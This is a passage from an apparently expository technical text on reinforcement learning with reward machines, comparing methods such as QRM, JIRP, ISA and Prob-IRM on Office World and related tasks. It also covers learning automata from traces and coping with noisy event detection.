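QRM missed the better coffee because it explored too little. It left its preferred route only through slips and random moves, which it made 10% of the time, and such moves rarely take an agent far through a maze. R-Max tries everything it has not yet tried often enough, and it found the better coffee in 82,000 steps without knowing the machine's rules. QRM might have done better with high initial Q-values, which Toro Icarte and colleagues used in 2022 to encourage exploration.

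### What the speeds measure

Trapasso and colleagues also ran six methods on each task separately, with 30 runs per task. These are the mean step counts for the 12 by 9 map. The numbers for the long task differ slightly from those above because they come from separate runs with a different test.

| Method | Coffee | Mail | Coffee and mail | Patrol | Long task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 128,973 | 201,835 | 355,070 | 469,313 | 1,267,449 |
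| QRM | 66,693 | 129,804 | 122,827 | 135,119 | 231,870 |
| R-Max | 59,691 | 77,797 | 155,347 | 103,211 | 287,066 |
| R-MaxRM | 21,777 | 26,232 | 28,682 | 26,953 | 30,238 |
| QR-Max | 30,376 | 27,619 | 30,325 | 29,950 | 38,312 |
| QR-MaxRM | 10,964 | 9,339 | 6,087 | 6,062 | 4,107 |

The first two rows show most clearly how much the machine's rules help a Q-learner. Both methods use the machine's current state, but only QRM also uses the rules. With them, it learns the coffee task about twice as fast and the long task more than five times as fast. The benefit grows with the number of machine states, because each step then updates more of the table.

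Q-learning is a weak baseline, though. R-Max isn't given the rules either, yet it beats QRM on three of the five tasks. QR-Max beats QRM on all five. Its one advantage over R-Max is the built-in fact that the machine's state does not affect how the agent moves. QRM relies on the same fact when it relabels a step. Much of QRM's lead over Q-learning may therefore come from this fact, and less from being given the order of the subgoals.

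The bottom row is odd because QR-MaxRM learns the longest task fastest. QR-Max takes about 3 times as many steps as QR-MaxRM on the coffee and mail tasks, 5 times as many on the next two, and 9 times as many on the long task. These ratios are nearly the same on the two larger maps, and they are very close to the number of states in each machine, which is 3, 3, 5, 5 and 9, excluding the failure state.

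A likely explanation is that QR-MaxRM counts every relabelled copy of a step as a separate try. With nine machine states, an action would then reach the threshold of 39 after only 5 real tries. The copies all record the same slip or successful move, so they add no evidence about how often the agent slips. R-MaxRM also has the rules and relabels each step, but it keeps a separate count for each machine state, so it still needs 39 real tries. Its step counts are close to those of QR-Max.

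If this is right, most of QR-MaxRM's lead comes from a lower threshold, and QR-Max could probably match it by lowering its own. Trapasso and colleagues report that training time grows roughly in proportion to the threshold. Very rough estimates of the transition probabilities also seem to be enough for these tasks, since QR-MaxRM still passed the test.

The original Office World, where moves never slip, leaves even less room to separate good methods. The map has 108 squares and the agent has four actions, so an agent that records what happens needs at most 432 tries to learn every move, plus the steps it spends walking between squares. If it also knows the reward machines, it can compute an optimal policy for each of the four tasks without further experience. Several methods reach the maximum score, so researchers can rank them only by speed, which depends heavily on settings such as the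 threshold or the learning rate.

Water World is harder to solve completely, because no agent can record every state and nobody knows the best possible score. Trapasso and colleagues adapted QR-Max to continuous states by treating each "bucket" of similar states as one state. On continuous versions of Office World and Frozen Lake, a small game about crossing ice, it came close to the optimal policy in about 50 episodes, while a deep Q-network needed more than 500. These tests did not include Water World.

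## Working out the order from experience

Writing a reward machine requires knowing the order of the subgoals. If nobody has written one, the agent has to work out the order from its own episodes. The agents below still receive events, such as "coffee" and "office", and a reward after each step. Unlike QR-Max, they never observe the machine's state, so they must also find out how many states there are.

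### Guessing a machine and correcting it

Xu and colleagues call their method joint inference of reward machines and policies (JIRP). The agent keeps a current guess at the machine, called the hypothesis, and a list of traces that have contradicted its guesses. It works as follows:

1. Start with any hypothesis and an empty list.
2. Run an episode of QRM as if the hypothesis were correct, and record the events and rewards.
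3. Work out which rewards the hypothesis gives for those events. If they match the real rewards, return to step 2.
4. If they differ, add the trace to the list.
5. Find the machine with the fewest states that gives the right rewards on every trace in the list. Make it the new hypothesis, reset the Q-values and return to step 2.

QRM uses the real reward to update the Q-values for the machine state that the agent believes it is in. For the other states, it has to use the rewards that the hypothesis predicts, so a wrong hypothesis also produces wrong Q-values.

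A small version of the coffee task shows how the hypothesis improves. The only events are coffee and office, steps without an event change nothing, and the episode ends on delivery. The agent's first hypothesis is a one-state machine that always gives a reward of 0.

| Trace | Events | Rewards | Smallest machine that fits all traces so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | coffee, office | 0, 1 | One state: every visit to the office earns 1 |
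| 2 | office | 0 | Two states: the office earns 1 after any earlier event |
| 3 | office, office | 0, 0 | Two states: the office earns 1 only after coffee |

The agent makes its first delivery by chance. A reward machine with one state is enough to explain that delivery, and it implies that the agent should walk straight to the office. When the agent does this, it earns no reward, which gives trace 2.

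The office must now earn 0 at the start and 1 after coffee, so the machine needs two states, u₀ and u₁. The traces do not yet determine what happens after a visit to the office in u₀, so several two-state machines fit. The table shows an unlucky choice, in which both coffee and office lead to u₁. Under that machine, the agent can earn a reward by entering the office, stepping out and stepping back in. It tries this and gets trace 3, where the second visit earns 0, so the machine must still have been in u₀. Only coffee can lead to u₁, and the hypothesis now correctly requires coffee before the office.

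Both wrong hypotheses predicted too much reward, so the agent tried to collect it and found the error. When a hypothesis predicts too little reward, the agent discovers the error only through random exploration, as with the first delivery.

The three traces also don't show what a second coffee does, so they fit a machine that returns to u₀ after a second coffee, as if the agent had dropped its cup. A trace of coffee, coffee, office would rule out that machine.

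### The cost of finding the smallest machine

Some machine will always fit the list, because one can be built with a separate state for every point in every trace. Such a machine would only store the list, so it would be useless for new traces. Requiring the fewest states forces the learner to treat different histories as equivalent wherever the list allows.

The smallest machine is hard to find, however. Deciding whether a machine with at most k states fits a given list of traces is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Xu and colleagues derive this from a 1978 result by Gold on finite automata. Their exact method writes the question as a logical formula for k = 1, then k = 2, and so on, and gives each formula to a general-purpose solver. The first k whose formula has a solution gives the smallest machine.

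With exact inference and long enough episodes, JIRP converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 as the number of episodes goes to infinity. The proof has three main steps:

1. The true machine fits every trace, so the smallest machine that fits never has more states than the true one.
2. There are finitely many machines of that size. A rejected machine never returns, because the trace that contradicted it stays on the list. The hypothesis therefore stops changing at some point.
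3. If the final hypothesis still gave a wrong reward for some possible sequence of events, a sequence of limited length would also reveal an error. Random exploration would eventually produce that sequence and change the hypothesis again, which contradicts step 2.

The limit in the last step is very large. For an environment with |S| states and a true machine with |U| states, the theorem requires episodes of at least

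2^(|S|+1) · (|U| + 1) − 1

steps. For coffee delivery on 108 squares with a three-state machine, this is about 2.6 × 10³³. The exponential appears because events alone do not reveal which square the agent is on. The proof therefore has to keep track of every set of squares the agent might be on, and 108 squares have 2¹⁰⁸ subsets. This is a worst-case bound, and the traces in the coffee example would take only a few dozen steps.

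The experiments used a faster inference method adapted from the RPNI algorithm. It builds a tree with one state for each beginning of each trace, then merges pairs of states as long as the result still gives the right rewards. Its running time is polynomial in the total length of the traces, but it may not find the smallest machine, so the first step of the proof no longer holds. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this version loses the guarantee, although its policies usually still became optimal. The episodes, at 1,000 steps in Office World and 400 in Craft World, were also far shorter than the theorem requires.

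Two other shortcuts keep the guarantee. The agent collects contradictory traces for 30 episodes before it infers a new machine. It also copies Q-values from an old machine state to a new one if the two would give the same rewards for every future sequence of events.

### How JIRP performed

Xu and colleagues ran JIRP ten times on each of their four Office World tasks and four Craft World tasks. They also tested it on a driving task in which a car must reach its destination while obeying right-of-way rules at every junction.

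| World | JIRP became optimal within | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Office World | 150,000 steps | about 60% of the optimum within 200,000 steps |
| Craft World | 400,000 steps | about 50% of the optimum within 600,000 steps |
| Driving | 100,000 steps | almost no reward in up to 2 million steps |

One baseline was the Q-learner described earlier, which has a list of the events so far. The other was a hierarchical method that uses neural networks to learn a controller for each event and a higher controller that chooses among them.

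Some of JIRP's lead over the Q-learner probably comes from the choice of tasks. In each grid world, two of the four tasks require the same event to happen twice, and the Q-learner's list cannot record repeats. The bow, for example, requires the workbench both before and after the wood. Xu and colleagues also did not run QRM with the correct machine on these tasks, so their results do not show how many extra steps the agent needed to find the machine.

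### Learning from successes, failures and unfinished attempts

*Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2019) presents ISA, a method that follows a similar cycle of guessing and correcting. Instead of using the sequence of rewards, ISA sorts traces by whether they end at the goal, at a dead end such as a broken decoration, or with the task unfinished. It then looks for a "subgoal automaton", a finite-state machine with one accepting state, where goal traces must end, and one rejecting state, where dead-end traces must end. Unfinished traces must end in neither.

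Unfinished traces provide much of the evidence about the order. If the agent enters the office without coffee and the episode continues, the trace shows that reaching the office is not enough to complete the task.

ISA finds the automaton with logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for a solution. Each trace becomes a list of facts, such as "coffee was observed at step 1". Fixed rules describe how any automaton moves from state to state and when it accepts a trace. A system called ILASP searches for the smallest set of transitions that classifies every trace correctly. If no automaton of the current size works, ISA adds a state and searches again.

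The transitions have logical conditions, such as "coffee and not office". One condition can cover many combinations of events. For example, "coffee and not office" applies whether or not there is also mail on the square. JIRP's machines need a separate transition for each combination.

Several restrictions make the search smaller. The patrol of A, B, C and D has three intermediate states, which the search could number in six ways without changing the automaton. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, add a rule that allows only one numbering. They also shorten the traces by removing consecutive repeats, and they forbid loops that lead back to an earlier state. This ban suits tasks that end but rules out a patrol that starts again at A.

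ISA waits until the agent has reached the goal once, then infers a new automaton as soon as a trace contradicts the current one. In earlier trials without this delay, ISA kept refining the paths to dead ends before the agent had reached the goal.

### How the search grows with the task

The 2020 paper measures ISA in all three worlds, with 20 runs per task. The agent trained on 50 random maps in Office World and 100 in Craft World. In Water World, the balls started each episode in random positions. The table gives the number of subgoals on the longest loop-free route through the automaton. Time is the total spent searching for automata in one run, and trace lengths are given after shortening.

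| Task | Subgoals | States | Time (seconds) | Traces used | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Office World** | | | | | |
| Coffee | 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 8.7 | 2.8 |
| Coffee and mail | 3 | 6 | 18.9 | 29.0 | 4.0 |
| Patrol | 4 | 6 | 163.2 | 54.9 | 5.5 |
| **Craft World** | | | | | |
| Plank | 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Bridge | 3 | 5 | 1.7 | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| Gold | 4 | 6 | 60.7 | 30.6 | 4.0 |
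| Bed | 4 | 7 | 2,140 | 37.1 | 4.0 |
| Axe | 4 | 7 | 2,990 | 46.6 | 4.3 |
| Gem | 5 | 8 | 6,179 | 116.8 | 5.2 |
| **Water World** | | | | | |
| Red, green, blue | 3 | 4 | 3.7 | 26.9 | 4.3 |
| Red then green; blue at any time | 3 | 6 | 129.5 | 48.4 | 4.4 |
| Red, green, blue, cyan | 4 | 5 | 111.8 | 61.4 | 5.5 |

The averages for the hardest tasks are too favorable because they leave out runs in which at least one search hit its two-hour limit. This happened in 5 of the 20 runs for the bed, 4 for the axe and 9 for the gem.

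Search time grows much faster than the amount of evidence. From the plank task to the gem task, the number of traces grows 27-fold and their length 2.4-fold, while search time grows about 30,000-fold. The agent can easily collect a hundred short traces, but finding the smallest automaton that fits them may take hours.

Adding states or subgoals makes the search longer. In Water World, letting the agent touch blue at any time adds two states but no subgoals, and the search takes 35 times as long. In Office World, the patrol task has as many states as delivering coffee and mail but one more subgoal, and its search takes almost nine times as long.

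Irrelevant events also slow the search. In the 2019 experiments, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues repeated the coffee-and-mail task with only the events it needs, removing A, B, C and D. ISA then used 46% fewer traces and found its automata 92% faster. An engineer who supplies a short list of relevant events therefore spares the learner some of the work of finding out which events matter.

Very few of the traces are successes. The patrol used, on average, 1.6 goal traces, 15.2 dead ends and 38.1 unfinished attempts. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues observe that the number of goal traces roughly matches the number of routes to the accepting state. For example, ISA used 3.3 goal traces for the axe, which has three acceptable orders. The agent can get the iron before the wood, between the wood and the workbench, or after the workbench.

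The steps for getting the gem can also be done in three orders, but the runs that finished used only 1.2 goal traces on average, so most of them had probably learned just one order. The smallest automaton need not accept an order that the agent has never completed, and an automaton for a single order needs six states instead of eight. The agent can still get the gem this way, but it may miss a shorter route on another map.

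Agents that learned their automata did nearly as well as agents with handwritten ones, except on tasks where searches timed out. They were slower on the patrol task because ISA replaced the automaton several times. After each replacement, a QRM agent starts again with empty tables. An option-based agent recovers sooner because it keeps its policies for conditions such as "reach coffee" and relearns only how to choose among them.

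### Correct on every possible trace

In the driving task, Xu and colleagues found that JIRP ended one typical run with an inferred machine that differed from the designer's but gave the same rewards for every sequence of events that could occur on that map. The convergence theorem guarantees only this kind of agreement, which is all the agent needs as long as it stays in the same environment.

The coffee task has a similar ambiguity. If the agent reaches a square that has both coffee and the office, the 2018 reward machine moves to "carrying coffee" and gives no reward, while ISA's automaton counts the delivery as complete. No square on the original map has both, so no trace from it could show the difference. The difference does matter on ISA's random maps, which sometimes place the two together.

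A map can also hide the order itself. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues show an office map on which the agent always sees coffee before it reaches the office. Because the map enforces this order, the smallest automaton for it only requires the agent to reach the office. That automaton is correct on every trace possible on that map, but on a map with a direct path it would send the agent to the office without coffee. Training on many random maps reduces this problem, which is one reason ISA's experiments used so many.

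More maps do not always help. If the list of events includes "goal achieved", the smallest automaton just waits for that event. It is correct on every map but contains no subgoals. To rule it out, the learner would need an example of something impossible, such as achieving the goal without doing anything first. The agent never experiences such a trace, so it would have to work out for itself what cannot happen.

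### When the reward does not reveal what to remember

The smallest machine that gives the right rewards can leave out facts the agent needs. In the Cookie domain, where a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, a one-state machine always gives the right reward. If JIRP started from that machine, no trace would contradict it, and the agent would never learn to remember which room it had checked.

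Toro Icarte and colleagues, in *Learning Reward Machines*, compare three machines that give the same rewards in this domain.

| Machine | What its states mean | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| One state | nothing | giving the right reward |
| Three states | press the button; check the blue room; go to the green room | acting optimally |
| Four states | no cookie; cookie in either room; cookie in green; cookie in blue | predicting what the agent will see |

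They would ideally look for the machine whose best policy earns the most reward, but that means computing the best policy for every candidate. They look instead for a machine that makes good predictions. A machine is "perfect" if its state, together with the current observation and action, predicts the next observation and reward as well as the entire history does:

Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, xₜ, aₜ)

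Here o is an observation, a is an action, r is a reward and x is the machine's state. If the agent has pressed the button and found the blue room empty, the cookie must be in the green room. Unlike the four-state machine, a one-state machine cannot distinguish this situation from the start of the episode, when there is no cookie anywhere, so it predicts badly.

The agent first collects traces by acting at random. A program then searches for a machine that predicts the next events well, and the agent uses the machine's state as memory while it learns a policy. Later traces can prompt a new search. Toro Icarte and colleagues tried exact optimisation methods and two kinds of local search, which repeatedly make small changes to a candidate machine. Local search worked best, especially with restarts.

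The method significantly outperformed A3C, PPO and ACER on Cookie and two other partially observable domains, Symbol and 2-Keys. For memory, those three deep reinforcement learning methods used a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. The agent did better still with a version of QRM adapted to partial observability. Ordinary QRM relabels every step for every machine state, including states in which the step could not have happened, such as finding a cookie in a state that means "no cookie". The method needs people to supply the events, and an event such as "a cookie is in this room" already gives the learner information about which kind of fact may be worth remembering.

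In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (August 2026) apply the same idea of a perfect machine to newer neural networks. They ask whether an agent learns what to remember from the reward itself. They call a reward "structurally dense" if at least one machine reproduces its expected return and every machine that does so is perfect. Otherwise, the reward is "structurally sparse". The cookie reward is sparse because a one-state machine can reproduce its expected return. In coffee delivery, however, a machine that doesn't track whether the agent has the coffee gives the wrong reward, which is why JIRP and ISA can recover the order from experience.

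The experiments covered five kinds of network with memory and one without, with ten runs for each setting. Some agents received an exploration bonus, an extra reward for observations that were new in that episode. The table gives success rates for two of the networks, LSTM and the newer GatedDeltaNet, with and without the E3B bonus.

| Task | What the agent must remember | LSTM | GatedDeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
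| MysteryPath | an invisible path, found by trial and error | 0.14 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.63 |
| MemoryS13 | one object seen near the start | 0.50 → 0.98 | 0.76 → 0.97 |
| TinyReproduce | ten symbols, to repeat in reverse | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.33 → 0.31 |

In MysteryPath, a one-state machine can give the reward for reaching the goal without storing anything about the path. The bonus encourages every agent to explore, but only some networks retain enough of what the agent finds. In MemoryS13, the reward depends on the remembered object, at least in a simplified version that removes the confusion between identical-looking corridor squares. The agent has to store only one fact, and the bonus encourages it to go and find that fact. In TinyReproduce, the symbols arrive whatever the agent does, so there is nothing to explore and the bonus makes almost no difference.

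Malegaonkar and colleagues then changed the rewards in MysteryPath and found that frequent rewards helped only when the agent had to remember the path to earn them. When they paid 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, GatedDeltaNet without any bonus succeeded in 67% of attempts, up from 17%. When they gave small rewards about as often for returning to familiar squares, the success rates of all five networks with memory fell to between 2% and 7%.

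## When events must be recognised and not given

All the learners so far receive correct events, including those that have to learn the reward machine. A real robot would have to detect coffee with a camera or another sensor, and it would sometimes be wrong.

### What one false signal does

Suppose the agent has the reward machine for coffee delivery and starts at (4, 6). It walks straight down, and a faulty sensor outputs "coffee" on the empty square (4, 5).

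| Action | New square | Detected event | True machine state | Agent's machine state | Real reward | Reward from the agent's machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (4, 6) | none | u₀ | u₀ | – | – |
| down | (4, 5) | coffee (false) | u₀ | u₁ | 0 | 0 |
| down | (4, 4) | office | u₀ | u₃ | 0 | 1 |

The agent's copy of the machine now records a delivery that never happened. No transition leads from u₁ back to u₀, or out of u₃, so later correct signals cannot fix the mistake. If the episode continues, the agent has no reason to look for coffee. Missing a real coffee signal does less damage, because the machine stays in u₀ and the agent can step off the square and back on.

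The false signal also affects later episodes. Suppose a QRM agent has learned the correct Q-values, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 1. At (4, 6) without coffee, "left" has a Q-value of 0.73 and "down" has 0.59. The false signal raises "down" to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the agent prefers to skip the coffee. If it then receives the real reward of 0 at the office, its Q-value for entering the office with coffee wrongly drops from 1 to 0. Later correct steps can undo both errors, but only if the sensor is usually right.

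An agent that has to infer the reward machine has a further problem, because no machine can fit both this episode and a real delivery. Both produce the trace "coffee, office", but only the real delivery gives a reward of 1, while this episode gives none.

### Learning where things are

*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) shows that one wrong label on a map can have this effect. Its example is a grid with two rows of five squares. Coffee is in the second square of the top row. In the bottom row, the second and third squares are obstacles and the fourth is the office. Suppose the sensor wrongly places an obstacle in the fourth square of the top row. From the coffee, the agent can go right, right and down, which earns the reward, or right, down and right, which crosses a real obstacle and earns nothing. On both routes it detects coffee, nothing,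 an obstacle and the office, in that order.

Some mistakes are harmless. If the task accepts either coffee or water, confusing the two makes no difference.

Verginis and colleagues extend JIRP, Xu and colleagues' method of guessing a reward machine and correcting it. For every square and event, their agent stores the probability that the event is true there. It updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule and treats an event as true if its probability is at least 0.5. If a sensor is right 80% of the time, each "coffee" reading multiplies the odds of coffee by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each "no coffee" reading divides them by 4. Starting from even odds, eight "coffee" readings and two "no coffee" readings give odds of 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. When the probabilities have changed enough, the agent discards its machine, Q-values and traces and starts again.

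The experiments tested the method on two 12 by 9 grids, with ten runs for each kind of sensor. In Office World, the agent had to fetch coffee, then fetch mail, then go to the office, all without hitting an obstacle. In Craft World, it had to build stairs by visiting the wood, toolshed, workbench, iron and factory in that order, and some mistakes reset its progress. The table gives the median number of steps to learn each task.

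| Sensor | Office World | Craft World |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 776,000 | 1,435,600 |
| Always wrong, and the agent knows it | 776,000 | 1,242,800 |
| Detection probabilities drawn from 0.1–0.9 | 818,300 | 1,531,200 |
| Detection probabilities drawn from 0.4–0.6 | 737,600 | 1,825,600 |

A sensor that is always wrong is as informative as a perfect one if the agent knows to reverse its readings. The Craft World results for these two sensors still differ by 13%, so chance probably explains much of the variation in the table. The worst sensors, in the last row, may have slowed learning in Craft World, but not in Office World.

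Sensor quality matters little because the agent learns the labels early. In Office World, even with the worst sensors, it needed only about six episodes, or at most 12,000 steps. This is easy under the assumptions that the map never changes and that the agent receives a reading for every square, not just its own, after every step. Most of the 1.2 million or more steps in Craft World therefore go into finding the reward machine and learning the policy.

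Ordinary Q-learning and a double deep Q-network (DDQN) failed on both tasks. But these agents started with random labels and never corrected them, so their failure is weak evidence of how well they would cope with an imperfect sensor. A separate experiment on 75 floor plans of real houses is a better test. The agent had to visit a bedroom or office and then the kitchen. With label updates, the method needed a median of 40,100 to 48,900 steps, depending on the sensor. Without them, it needed 189,900, even after Verginis and colleagues left out 12 floor plans on which inferring the reward machine took too long.

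### When the same mistake repeats

Averaging many readings works only if the errors are independent. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, study agents that know the reward machine and train with correct rewards, but must act without being told the true events. They compare three ways to estimate the machine's state:

- **Most likely event:** Treat the detector's best guess as certain and update the machine with it.
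- **Independent updating:** Keep a probability for each machine state, and treat each new detection as independent of earlier ones.
- **Direct prediction:** Train a model to predict the machine's state from everything the agent has observed in the episode.

In the gold-mining example, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but cannot reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite. Suppose the robot believes a square has a 30% chance of containing gold. If it treats each dig there as an independent chance of finding gold, its belief that it has gold rises to 1 − 0.7² = 51% after two digs and 97% after ten. The true chance is still 30%, because every dig is in the same square.

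The three methods led to different behaviour.

| Environment | Most likely event | Independent updating | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | digs up pyrite and takes it to the depot | digs repeatedly in the same places | digs in several places |
| Traffic light | reverses through red lights | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | does the chores | wanders outside the kitchen | does the chores |

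The driving agent has only a forward-facing camera, so it cannot see the light while reversing. The light is red less than half the time, so an agent that relies on the most likely event always assumes it has not broken a rule. In the kitchen task, each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already. An agent that applies this chance again at every step soon becomes almost certain that all the chores are done, without going in to check.

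Direct prediction learned about as quickly as an agent given the true events in all four environments, including a colour-matching robot task. Recurrent networks that did not use the machine made little progress. However, direct prediction needs training data labelled with the true machine states. Li and colleagues collected 2,000 episodes for each of the three larger environments, totalling between 103,000 and 3.7 million steps. A new task with a different machine would need new labels.

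They also prove that when the agent sees the full state, as in Office World, hiding the true events does not lower the best possible return. The agent could in principle work out the events from where it has been. Any loss of return in Office World therefore comes from the difficulty of learning.

### Learning the machine from noisy traces

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, which learns both the reward machine and the policy from noisy events. Parać and colleagues extended it in 2026 to continuous environments such as Water World.

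Even an accurate sensor can leave a lot of doubt about a rare event. Suppose a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, and 2 of the 108 squares have coffee. The probability that a "coffee" signal is true is

(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65

An equally accurate office sensor does worse. Only one square is the office, so more than half of its signals are false.

Prob-IRM builds on ISA, the automaton learner of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, and works as follows:

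1. Record the probability of each event at every step of an episode.
2. Draw several possible clean traces from these probabilities. With a probability of 0.65, for example, about 65% of the traces include the coffee.
3. Search for a small machine that explains most of the traces. Each unexplained trace adds a penalty, which is larger for traces that were drawn often. The search can therefore ignore a rare trace if explaining it would make the machine too complicated.
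4. Learn a policy that uses the probability of each machine state.
5. If the machine predicts the outcomes of episodes badly, learn a new one.

The last step requires the agent to know for certain whether each episode ended in success, failure or neither. This is a strong assumption for a robot that can't reliably detect coffee, although a human supervisor could provide the information.

The 2024 experiments used Office World with three noise levels, at which 90%, 80% or 50% of a noisy sensor's positive signals were true. When only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, or both the coffee and mail sensors in the task that required collecting both, Prob-IRM usually did about as well as agents with handwritten machines. It did worse at the highest noise level in the coffee-and-mail task and at the two highest in the patrol task. When all the relevant sensors were noisy in the coffee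 task, training at the 50% level did not finish within 24 hours. Parać and colleagues put the practical limit at about 75%.

These percentages understate the sensors' overall accuracy. Only two of the 108 squares have coffee, so a sensor whose "coffee" signals are correct 80% of the time is wrong on about one step in 200. The chance of any coffee error on a 13-step delivery is about 6%.

The 2026 experiments compared Prob-IRM with ISA, which does not account for noise, and with a recurrent network. They used reliabilities of 100%, 90% and 80%, and again added noise either to the first required event only or to both coffee and mail.

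| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | solved at all levels | much worse with noise | unreliable |
| Coffee and mail | solved at all levels | much worse with noise | failed |
| Patrol | solved at 100% and 90%, worse at 80% | failed with noise | failed |
| Red, green, blue | solved at all levels | much worse with noise | learned much more slowly |
| Red then green; blue at any time | solved at all levels | much worse with noise | solved, but more slowly |
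| Red, green, blue, cyan | solved at all levels | failed at all levels | failed |

In a separate test, Parac and colleagues varied the length of the patrol with 80% reliable sensors. Agents did well with up to three locations, worse with four and very badly with five. One reason is that fewer successful traces show every required event. If each event has an 80% chance of appearing in a sampled trace, all of them appear in 51% of traces for three locations, 41% for four and 33% for five. This decline is gradual, so the sudden drop in performance is probably also due to the difficulty of searching for a larger machine.

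More realistic detectors reduced performance even in the coffee task. Parac and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 1,000 random episodes to recognise events from the agent's observations. The average F1 score, which is 1 for a detector that misses nothing and raises no false alarms, was 0.94 for coffee but only 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. With these detectors, agents settled on worse policies even when they were given the correct machine. Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than these agents.

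Prob-IRM also uses independent updating, so it can make the same mistake as the gold miner. In the example with 99% accurate sensors, a square with no coffee signal still has about a 0.02% chance of containing coffee. If the agent combines these chances as if they were independent, then after 500 steps without a signal it holds a 9% belief that it has coffee, even if it has only walked back and forth between two empty squares.

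This accumulation may explain why, surprisingly, Prob-IRM beat agents with a handwritten reward machine for the coffee task when all the relevant sensors were noisy. The handwritten machine allows coffee and office to occur together, so a little probability moves to "delivered" at every step. The episode ends once the agent's estimated probability of having finished rises above one half. Parac and colleagues found that this probability built up more slowly with the learned machine.

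### Replacing hand-built labels

The methods above still need a fixed list of events and a sensor for each one. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, published in March 2026, removes the labelling function and puts formulas about the agent's observations on the machine's transitions. In Office World, the observation is the agent's position (x, y). A symbolic reward machine could move from u₀ to u₁ when x = 3 and y = 6, rather than on the event "coffee". On a continuous version of the map, the condition could be 3 ≤ x < 4 and 6 ≤ y < 7.

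The paper presents two learning methods. QSRM works like QRM and has the same convergence guarantee, but it must be given the whole symbolic machine. LSRM learns the machine by guessing and correcting, as JIRP does. In the paper's tests, the symbolic methods matched existing reward-machine methods and outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning.

RM-VLM, the November 2026 method for building reward machines from task descriptions, connects each machine's events to images. The designer no longer has to write a formula for "coffee", but a vision model has to recognise coffee when it appears.

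| Method | What the designer still provides |
|---|---|
| QSRM | the machine's states, transitions, formulas and rewards |
| LSRM with given formulas | a list of possible formulas |
| LSRM with templates | the general form of the formulas |
| RM-VLM | a description of the task, and images that show the relevant events |

Symbolic machines suit observations made up of a few meaningful numbers. Writing a useful formula for the pixels of a camera image would be much harder. The paper uses linear formulas, which can describe a square on a map exactly. In Water World, touching a ball depends on the distance between two centres, so the exact condition is a circle, which linear formulas can only approximate. A formula such as "x = 3 and y = 6" also stops working if someone moves the coffee machine, while a "coffee" event would still have the right meaning.

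Both approaches can still produce recognition errors. If the position sensor is off by one square, a symbolic machine changes state in the wrong place. A vision model may misread similar images the same way every time, the kind of repeated error that misled the gold miner.

Li and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, could detect events without extra training. They gave it pictures of the traffic-light environment and asked for the colour of the agent's square. Its answers were nearly as useful for estimating the reward machine's state as those of a model trained on the environment. The recognition task was easy and the graphics were simple, and they did not train a driving policy with GPT-4o's answers.

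### Telling the failures apart

A learning curve shows that an agent is earning too little reward, but not why. The agent may be recognising events incorrectly, using the wrong reward machine or following a poor policy. In a simulator, where the true events are available, a researcher can check these causes in that order.

| Check | If the check fails | Example from the coffee task |
|---|---|---|
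| Do the detected events match the true ones? | wrong event | a false "coffee" signal sends the agent to the office |
| Given the true events, does the machine produce the real rewards? | wrong machine | the machine rewards every visit to the office |
| Does the agent do as well as the best policy for the correct machine? | poor policy | the agent uses the nearest coffee square and takes 25 steps instead of 13 |

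ISA's failure on the red–green–blue–cyan task shows why the checks are useful. ISA failed even with perfect sensors, so noise alone does not explain the result. Parac and colleagues attribute this to their training setup, which gave ISA so many contradictory traces at once that its search for a machine ran out of time. With the trained classifiers, even agents with the correct machine did badly, so the main problem there was probably recognising the events.

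A false event can lead to a wrong machine, which then rewards the wrong behaviour. Other errors can be harmless or helpful. In the kitchen task, the agent that trusts the most likely event assumes that no chores are done. This is often wrong, but it makes the agent go into the kitchen, where it can see what needs doing. So a good learning curve does not prove that the agent recognises events correctly.

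### How much of the speed survives

Uncertain events need not slow learning much if the agent can correct its labels early. Verginis and colleagues' agents learned at similar speeds with good and bad sensors, but the map was fixed and they had readings from every square. Policy learning also keeps most of its speed with direct prediction, not counting the labelled episodes needed beforehand.

Agents need far more steps than in the original experiments when they must also learn the machine. QRM learned four Office World tasks within 50,000 steps when it had the machines and correct events. Verginis and colleagues' agents needed a median of 776,000 steps for one task. The tasks and settings differ, but noise cannot explain the gap because the sensor was perfect. The 2026 version of Prob-IRM collects 32,768 steps for each round of policy updates, so 50,000 steps would not cover two rounds. It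 uses more steps partly because it relies on neural networks and random maps.

On this evidence, I think agents can still learn good policies for short tasks with mostly reliable sensors, but they need more experience. Prob-IRM struggled with patrols of four and five locations, which suggests that this does not yet extend to long tasks in which every event is uncertain.

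## Whether the results carry over to open-ended agents

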